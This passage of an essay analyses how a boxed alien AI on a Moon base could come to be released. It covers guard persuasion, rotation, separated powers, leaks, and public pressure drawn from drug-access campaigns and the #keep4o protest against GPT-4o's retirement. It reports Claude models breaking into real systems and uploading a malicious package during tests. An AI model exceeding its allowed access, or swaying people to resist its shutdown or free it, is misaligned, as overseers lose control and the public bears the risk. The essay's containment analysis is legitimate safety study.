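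This is bad news for keepers whose AI can offer something as valuable as a cure. However, the participants earned only about €14 on average, and their deals did outsiders very little harm. In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues combined 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people and found that people who work together are more dishonest when it harms nobody else. Guards who believe a release could kill everyone should therefore behave better than Schikora's officials. The same analysis found that group members' behaviour is correlated when they interact repeatedly, which is a reason not to treat the guards as independent.

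A two-person rule may still work in other settings. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) had two people decide together whether to offer a bribe. Deciding jointly made no difference in a single round, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

The keepers could have each guard vote alone, without knowing how the others voted. That would prevent two guards from talking each other into a release. It would also prevent a guard who had noticed a trick from warning the rest, so the keepers might let guards share only objections.

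### Rotation

The German federal government regularly moves officials to new posts to prevent corruption. Abbink tested this approach in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* by pairing bribers and officials at random in every round. The random pairs exchanged significantly smaller bribes than fixed pairs did, and fewer bad decisions resulted from bribery. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that firms offered bribes just as often under rotation, but officials accepted fewer of them.

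Rotating the guards should limit attachment, because a guard who leaves after a month has little time to become the AI's friend. But it also lets the AI try its arguments on more people. Suppose one person in a hundred would release the AI within a month of meeting it, and the other ninety-nine never would. Keepers who use the same guard for ten years run a total risk of 1%. If they bring in a new guard every month, the total risk over ten years is about 70%. With six guards who take turns, it is about 6%, and each guard still gets long breaks from the AI. The small team seems the better choice, unless attachment turns out to be by far the greater danger.

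### Waiting periods and Ulysses

A compulsory delay protects against decisions that people would soon regret. Some American states make buyers wait a few days for a handgun, and the economists Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin estimated in 2017 that such laws reduce gun homicides by about 17%. A delay would do little to stop the guard with the dying daughter. And when a request is good, patients die while the keepers wait.

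In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, so that the only man who hears the song can't steer the ship. He orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The keepers could divide the work the same way. The guards who talk with the AI would have no power to release it, and the people with that power would never read what it wrote. Even if the AI persuaded the guards, they would have to pass its argument on to someone who could release it.

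The arrangement has the same drawback as Ulysses's. If he had seen a rock ahead, his crew would not have heard him shout. Likewise, the people who could release the AI would miss a true warning, or good evidence that it was safe. They could allow short written summaries from the guards, but every summary gives the AI back a little of its influence.

A stronger commitment would prevent anyone from changing the decision. The keepers could build the computer without any means of connecting it to other machines, and add a timer that destroys it after two years. No guard could then give in to a plea for more time. But the timer would also destroy a friendly AI that was halfway to a cure. The keepers would also give up everything a trustworthy AI could do outside the box, such as running a laboratory or responding to an epidemic as it spread.

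Even this box would have one opening, because the AI's answers have to reach people who can use them. A guard who couldn't open the box could still pass on a blueprint, and someone on Earth could build it. To eliminate any chance of release, the keepers would have to stop the answers too, leaving them no reason to run the AI.

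## Public pressure to release

The AI can get out without persuading any of its guards if the people who command them order its release. Hippke and Learned describe how this could happen. The staff go home after work with their own feelings about the experiment, and somebody tells the public. People who want the AI freed for religious or philosophical reasons find each other, and a promised cure for cancer or a message of salvation may turn them into a cult. Perhaps a majority comes to agree with them. Hippke and Learned doubt that a democratic government could then resist its own people. Since dictatorships "are unstable and eventually overthrown", they expect the AI to get out under either kind of government.

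### Somebody talks

The keepers can hide what their Moon base is for, but hardly the base itself, because amateurs track rocket launches. The secret then depends on everyone who knows the purpose. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes used three exposed secrets, including the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, to estimate how often people talk. His best estimate was about four in a million per person per year. If N people keep a secret for t years, and each has a chance p of exposing it in any year, the chance that it gets out is roughly

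1 − e^(−pNt).

For a thousand people, that rate gives a 4% chance of a leak within ten years and 33% within a century, which is much slower than Hippke and Learned expect. But Grimes counted about 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as keepers of the surveillance secret, and most of them probably knew little about it. If only one in a hundred of the people he counted knew the secret, the rate is a hundred times higher, and the Moon project has a 98% chance of leaking within ten years. A guard who believes that his employers are withholding a cure for cancer also has a better reason to talk than most people with a secret.

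A guard might leak a copy of the alien program to another government rather than to the public. Americans learned of the atomic bomb only when one destroyed Hiroshima, but the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall had already passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Hall said later that he had feared what would happen if one country alone had the bomb, and a guard might have similar fears about the program.

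News from the base could also turn the public against the AI. A guard who goes home frightened could tell reporters that his government is talking to something it can't control, and the public might then demand that the keepers set off the fusion bombs.

### What astronomers have promised to disclose

If astronomers found the message, their own rules would call for them to announce it. The current rules are the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated June 1. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026), which issued the declaration, said in a press release that it was the first major overhaul in over 15 years and that more than 350 researchers and practitioners had taken part.

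Discoverers need not disclose anything while they are checking a signal. Once they confirm it, they should promptly and fully inform the public, the scientific community and the Secretary General of the United Nations. Their report should include any information found in the signal, and they should store the data in at least two repositories in different places. They should not reply to the signal until international consultations have taken place.

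The declaration does not mention running a program that arrives in a message. A conversation with an AI on the Moon sends nothing to the stars, so the keepers could talk with it for years without breaking the rule about replies. The rules are also voluntary. Garrett, who led the 2026 update, points out that neither governments nor companies are parties to it, and Cooper adds that military scientists might be less willing to share a discovery than civilian ones. Even astronomers who want to check a signal quietly may be unable to. The press reported a candidate signal called blc1 while researchers were still analysing it, and the signal turned out to be radio interference from Earth.

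Turchin proposes keeping the message secret. He warns that if people knew the position and frequency of a strong enough signal, they could download the program with a private dish one to three metres across. Garrett agrees that nobody can take back published data, but he thinks secrecy is riskier than openness.

The case for secrecy depends on how many people can receive the signal. If any large telescope can pick it up, keeping it secret delays its spread only briefly. In the Moon scenario, only one group has the message, so publishing the code would lead to thousands of unguarded copies of the AI instead of one well-guarded copy.

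The keepers could instead announce that the message exists and explain why they are withholding the program. Turchin would object that the news alone is dangerous, because other countries would start looking for the signal. He compares it to the atomic bomb, whose biggest secret was that it could be built at all. But keepers caught hiding a possible cancer cure would find it hard to convince anyone that they did so for safety. Garrett describes public trust in an open scientific account as perhaps the astronomers' most effective instrument, and the keepers would need that trust most when they had to refuse a popular demand.

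### Other countries want it too

Turchin describes what might happen if the world learned that one country had received a message from the Andromeda galaxy. Other countries would hurry to build radio telescopes and point them the same way, for fear of missing a strategic advantage. The first country could swear never to run the program and beg the others not to run it, but they could not tell whether it was keeping its word, because a computer running an alien AI looks much like any other computer.

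Suppose ten countries have the program, and each has a 5% chance of running it in any given year. The chance that at least one runs it is 40% in the first year and over 99% within ten years. A country that never runs its own copy could still suffer the consequences of another country running one.

Political scientists and astronomers have argued about a similar danger. In 2020, Wisian and Traphagan warned that governments might fight to monopolise contact with aliens, and recommended guarding radio telescopes somewhat like nuclear power plants. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, replied that a monopoly was very unlikely. It would require a signal strong enough to carry a lot of information, yet so weak that only the largest telescopes could receive it. The signal would also have to contain physics powerful enough to dominate the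 world with, but simple enough to understand quickly. Wright and his coauthors compare the people receiving it to medieval scholars with a translated textbook on nuclear weapons, who could have done nothing with it.

Even so, Wright and colleagues accept that a government might start a conflict merely because it believed a monopoly existed. They expect heavy security to encourage that belief and recommend sharing data instead.

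Their reply is less reassuring when the message contains an AI. Unlike a textbook, an oracle could answer a medieval scholar's questions, explain the physics step by step and suggest which tools to build first. The scholar would still lack the industry to enrich uranium, so the advantage might take years to arrive. Garrett adds that a country can gain from a message without a monopoly on it, as long as it decodes and uses the contents before its rivals do. He expects large companies to join in, because some already have the computing power, the AI and, in a few cases, the ground stations.

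In an exercise called A Sign in Space, the organisers transmitted a simulated alien message. A community of thousands extracted the signal within days, but decoding the picture in it, a diagram of amino acids, took another year. At that pace, a real race could last long enough for governments to negotiate. The keepers could reduce the pressure by inviting foreign inspectors to the base and sharing every cure, so that no other country had to fear being left out. However, each new partner would add people who could leak the program.

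### Five days in March

Once the public hears that the AI has offered a cure, patients and their families will probably be the first to demand it. Drug companies and regulators already face such demands because they withhold drugs that might save dying patients.

Josh Hardy was seven years old and in intensive care in Memphis when his doctors asked the company Chimerix for brincidofovir, an antiviral drug still in trials. Cancer treatment and a bone marrow transplant had weakened his immune system, and he had caught a virus it could not fight off. The doctors applied under a compassionate use programme, which lets seriously ill patients receive unapproved drugs outside a trial. Chimerix refused, as it had refused hundreds of similar requests since government money for its earlier programme ran out in 2012. Its chief executive, Kenneth Moch, had never heard of Josh, according to Princeton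 Alumni Weekly.

| March 2014 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Josh's mother asks for help in a Facebook post |
| 7 | The family sets up a "Save Josh Hardy" page |
| 9 | CNN covers the story at night |
| 10 | Fox & Friends covers it in the morning, and Chimerix's executives and board receive 15,000 emails and 3,000 phone calls, some of them threatening |
| 11 | Chimerix announces a new trial with Josh as its first patient, and Moch and his wife spend the night in a hotel under assumed names |
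| 12 | Josh begins treatment on the day his supporters had planned to protest at the company's office |

Chimerix refused because it had 55 employees and was testing the drug for a different use, and Moch thought that stopping to help individual patients would delay approval and lead to more deaths. "It was about saving many Joshes," he said. The Los Angeles Times' *Drugmaker reverses course, offers treatment to stricken 7-year-old* (2014) explains that the company also worried that other families would campaign to avoid being given a placebo, and that deaths among very ill patients would count against the drug. The worry about deaths has little support. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed almost 9,000 such requests, it found only two cases in which a bad outcome had interrupted a company's trials, and both trials later resumed.

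The campaign did not change Moch's mind, and a year later he said he would do the same again. But it led his company to reverse its decision in five days. Less than a month later he had lost his job, which he blamed on the campaign's effect on the board. If a keeper on the Moon refused a popular demand, his superiors might likewise replace him with someone more accommodating.

In less than 36 hours, Chimerix and the FDA created a trial in which all 20 patients would receive the drug and doctors would collect data. This allowed the company to treat Josh without setting a precedent for individual exceptions. By August 2015 the trial had enrolled 200 people. Fewer than 40% of the first 85 had died, while earlier reported death rates from the infection were as high as 80%. The trial had no untreated group for comparison, so some of that difference may come from which patients took part.

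The AI's keepers could prepare a similar compromise by offering the public a tested treatment that the AI produced while still in its box. This could satisfy most people, who would probably want the cure more than they wanted the AI to be free. The compromise fails if the AI refuses to supply a cure until somebody releases it, because patients who want the cure would then demand the AI's release too.

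Richard Plotkin, a retired lawyer who led much of the campaign, had resolved to get Josh the drug or destroy Chimerix. He later said that he also had a duty to the hundreds or thousands of children who might have lost the drug if he had put the company out of business. He and Moch became friends. But he changed his mind after the decision, and if the public changed its mind after an AI had been released, it would be too late.

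### Two regulators under pressure

Within days of Josh's treatment, another boy's parents were asking for much more. Duke Science & Society's *The FDA vs. the flash mob* describes their campaign to have the FDA approve experimental drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy before the decisive studies were done. Boys with the disease lack a protein called dystrophin, so their muscles break down, and most die young.

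One such drug was eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics. Its main study had 12 patients, and after more than three years of treatment their muscles contained on average about 0.9% of the normal amount of dystrophin. Hundreds of patients, relatives and supporters came to a meeting of the FDA's outside advisers in April 2016. The advisers voted narrowly that the evidence was not good enough, and the agency's own reviewers opposed approval.

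Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, overruled the agency's reviewers. Ellis Unger, a senior reviewer, appealed, warning that the agency would be selling families "a scientifically elegant placebo". The FDA's commissioner deferred to Woodcock, and the agency approved the drug in September 2016 on condition that Sarepta run a larger trial to confirm a benefit. Eight years later, Sarepta had not reported the trial's results.

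Woodcock based her decision on the small rise in dystrophin, so nobody can prove that the families' campaign decided it. But the case uncomfortably resembles the Moon base. The people closest to the evidence said no, but one person above them, who had heard the same evidence and the same families, had the authority to overrule them.

In an earlier case, the FDA refused to lift its ban on a supposed cancer cure that many Americans wanted. In the 1970s, promoters sold laetrile, a substance made from apricot kernels, as a cancer treatment without good evidence that it worked. More than twenty states legalised it, and a 1977 Harris poll found that more people opposed the federal ban than supported it. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the drug laws made no exception for the terminally ill. Moertel and colleagues then tested laetrile on 178 cancer patients and reported in 1982 that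 it had not helped them and that some had shown signs of cyanide poisoning.

Laetrile shows that a democracy can refuse its people a promised cure, but patients got it anyway. Some went to clinics in Mexico, and for about ten years a federal judge let terminally ill people import it. The FDA could tolerate these exceptions because each patient who took laetrile endangered only themselves, whereas a single exception for a boxed AI would be a complete failure of containment.

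People can also change the law when a regulator will not yield. The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 lets dying patients ask companies for experimental drugs without going through the FDA, though the companies may still refuse. *Ethics framework for treatment use of investigational drugs* notes that such treatment needs no institutional oversight.

### A committee that patients could not lobby

After the Josh Hardy campaign, Johnson & Johnson wanted a way to decide compassionate use requests that did not depend on how well patients or their families came across on television. In 2015 it turned to Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University who had been one of the few people to defend Chimerix in public. According to NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committee*, the company approached him because he had worked on how to allocate organs for transplant.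 *A Pilot Experiment in Responding to Individual Patient Requests for Compassionate Use* (Caplan, Bateman-House and Waldstreicher, 2019) describes the committee he set up, which had ten members from five countries, including doctors, ethicists and patient representatives.

The committee's first drug was daratumumab, for a cancer of the bone marrow, and at first there was too little of it to go round. Requests went through these stages:

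1. The company's doctors turned away patients who could join a trial, had not tried the approved treatments, or faced unacceptable risks.
2. Staff at the university removed the names of the patient and the doctor, the country, and the patient's race and gender.
3. The members discussed the case, and three of them voted. The committee kept the voters' names secret until the day before the meeting, so that nobody could lobby them.
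4. The voters could approve the request, decline it or ask for more information, normally within five working days.
5. The company made the final decision.

The members gave most weight to the risk of harm, the evidence that the drug would help, and whether the patient was fit enough to benefit. They used age and dependants only to break ties, and refused to consider a patient's job, income or marriage. Some remembered the outrage over a Seattle committee that had chosen dialysis patients partly by such criteria in the early 1960s.

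Johnson & Johnson's *The Compassionate Use Advisory Committee (CompAC)* shows that the company received 324 requests in 19 months and excluded 144. The committee reviewed the other 180 and recommended approving 163 (91%). The company approved 165. The extra two were probably early cases that the committee declined for lack of information, which the company then obtained.

A committee like this could help the AI's keepers by voting on every proposed trade with the AI. The keepers could withhold which guard had asked and whose relative was ill, and keep the voters' names secret from the public and the AI. The original committee also worked fast enough to answer the complaint that rules are always too slow for dying patients.

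The committee never faced the hardest part of the guards' problem, though. Its members chose among patients for a drug that probably worked, and a mistake harmed one person or wasted one course of treatment. They approved nine out of ten requests. They could not learn from their decisions, because the company was unable to tell them how the patients had fared. No one could disguise a request to release the AI, since there would be only one AI and everyone would know about it.

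### Believers and a chatbot called back from retirement

The cult that Hippke and Learned describe would not be the first to form around AI. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future to develop and worship a god based on AI. The god did not yet exist, and the church had little visible following. Levandowski closed it around the end of 2020 and announced its revival in 2023.

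In 2025, some chatbot users believed they had made a spiritual discovery, with no founder to lead them. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a LessWrong essay by Adele Lopez, describes how their chatbots had begun to speak as awakened beings, often in mystical language about spirals and recursion. Some users posted texts meant to bring out the same personality in other people's chatbots, and some published manifestos for AI rights. Lopez traced many of the cases to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Nobody knows how many people were involved, and some may have been playing along.

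A cult of this size could not win an election. It would be more dangerous if one of its members worked at the Moon base, or if a guard joined it after a few months of talking with the AI.

GPT-4o also had a much larger group of defenders, most of whom did not worship it. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the slogan #keep4o. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock (2025)* had cried all morning. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human (2026)* analyses 1,482 posts from the protest. In about 27% of them, users expressed an emotional bond with the model, and in about 13% they said they relied on it for work or other practical tasks. Others objected mainly to having no choice.

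Users opposed GPT-4o's removal without needing any prompting from the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern.

OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded despite protest. OpenAI (2026) said on January 29 that it had brought the model back partly because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to other models, and that it would now remove it from ChatGPT on February 13. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, but this figure understates its support because only subscribers could choose it. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust".

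Some users had made their own substitutes instead of waiting for an answer, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The campaign was still active eight months after the model was withdrawn, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). On October 7 a supporter called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware could then run GPT-4o, and OpenAI could never switch it off again. This is the kind of release the keepers on the Moon fear most, although GPT-4o was a fairly harmless chatbot.

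*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles (2026)* sorts about 57,000 of the movement's posts by theme. Around 11% concerned collective action and 10% concerned users' rights and AI governance, so a good part of the discussion had become political.

The campaign kept GPT-4o available to its users for about six more months. OpenAI could tolerate this concession because it could withdraw the model later. If a campaign got an alien AI out of its box, six months would be long enough for the AI to make its release permanent.

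But GPT-4o had talked with each of its defenders, often every day, while the AI on the Moon talks only with a few guards. The public would know it from leaked conversations and news reports. People may pity it, and would certainly be interested in its cures, but they are less likely to feel that they are losing a friend.

### Majorities and governments

A majority might not want the AI released. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. An AI from another star would presumably frighten more people than a chatbot. But about two in five people develop cancer at some point, and nearly everyone else knows someone who has had it, so opinion could change quickly after the first cure worked.

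Governments can defy a majority for a long time. Britain's Parliament abolished hanging for murder in the 1960s and did not bring it back, although polls showed majority support for the death penalty for roughly fifty years afterwards. Laetrile's supporters could not end the federal ban either. Voters rarely throw out a government over a single issue. A cancer cure might be an exception, since far more people would gain from it than from restoring the death penalty.

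Hippke and Learned also ask whether a democratic government should resist its people's demand for release. Haggstrom's condition for building superintelligence, the informed consent of a solid majority of humanity, seems to support release if most people want it. But a bare majority of Americans is about 2% of the world's population, and their vote would decide for the other 98%. Consent would also have to be informed, which is impossible while the keepers hide what they know. If most people worldwide had seen the evidence and still chose release, the keepers would have a much weaker case for refusing. They could argue only that the majority had no right to risk the lives of those who voted no, or of people not yet born.

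The fall of a dictatorship need not lead to the AI's release, because the new rulers can keep it confined or destroy it. A regime that expects to fall may also destroy the AI rather than leave it to its successors. South Africa built six nuclear weapons under apartheid, and its last white government dismantled them before the 1994 election that ended its rule.

A revolution would still bring a period of high risk, though it would not make release certain. Guards may stop receiving pay or orders, rival factions may want the AI as an ally, and a new government may free the old one's prisoners, including the AI, on principle.

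### The box that companies do not build

In 2026, AI companies test their best new models for a while and then sell access to them, without waiting for the public to demand their release. Customers pay for models that can use the internet, read company files and carry out tasks on their own, so the connections that the Moon keepers would refuse are a large part of the product. The company deciding whether to release a model also earns money if it does and loses customers to its rivals if it waits.

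Release can still be partial. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos. Such limits mainly keep dangerous skills from people who would misuse them, whereas the keepers on the Moon want to stop the AI itself from acting.

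A company's attempt to isolate a model can fail without the model persuading anyone. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

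No guard had to give in, because nobody knew the box was open. Hippke and Learned let readers imagine any safety devices they like, so they leave out this kind of failure. A computer on the Moon with only a text channel would be harder to connect by accident, but people would still have to install and maintain that channel. They could make mistakes even if neither compassion nor the promise of a cancer cure influenced them.

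Many employees of AI companies want more caution. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks and admit outside testers, and would let the government block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

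David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic could indeed pay for assessments and testers more easily than a small firm could. That is a reason to examine who would pay, but it is not evidence about whether the dangers are real.

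Another objection appeals to patients, much as the AI does when it tells a guard how many people died today. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He made this argument without an AI prompting him. People who sincerely believe in a promised cure, including some who stand to profit, can create pressure to release the AI.

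The argument has force if AI brings cures sooner, but how much depends on the length of the delay. A 90-day wait postpones a cure by at most 90 days, and by less if researchers make good use of existing models in the meantime. Andreessen can ignore the lives a delay might save because he considers it a category error to fear that AI will decide to kill people. If he is wrong, he has overlooked the people a rushed system could kill, much as Josh Hardy's supporters at first overlooked the other patients waiting for the same drug.
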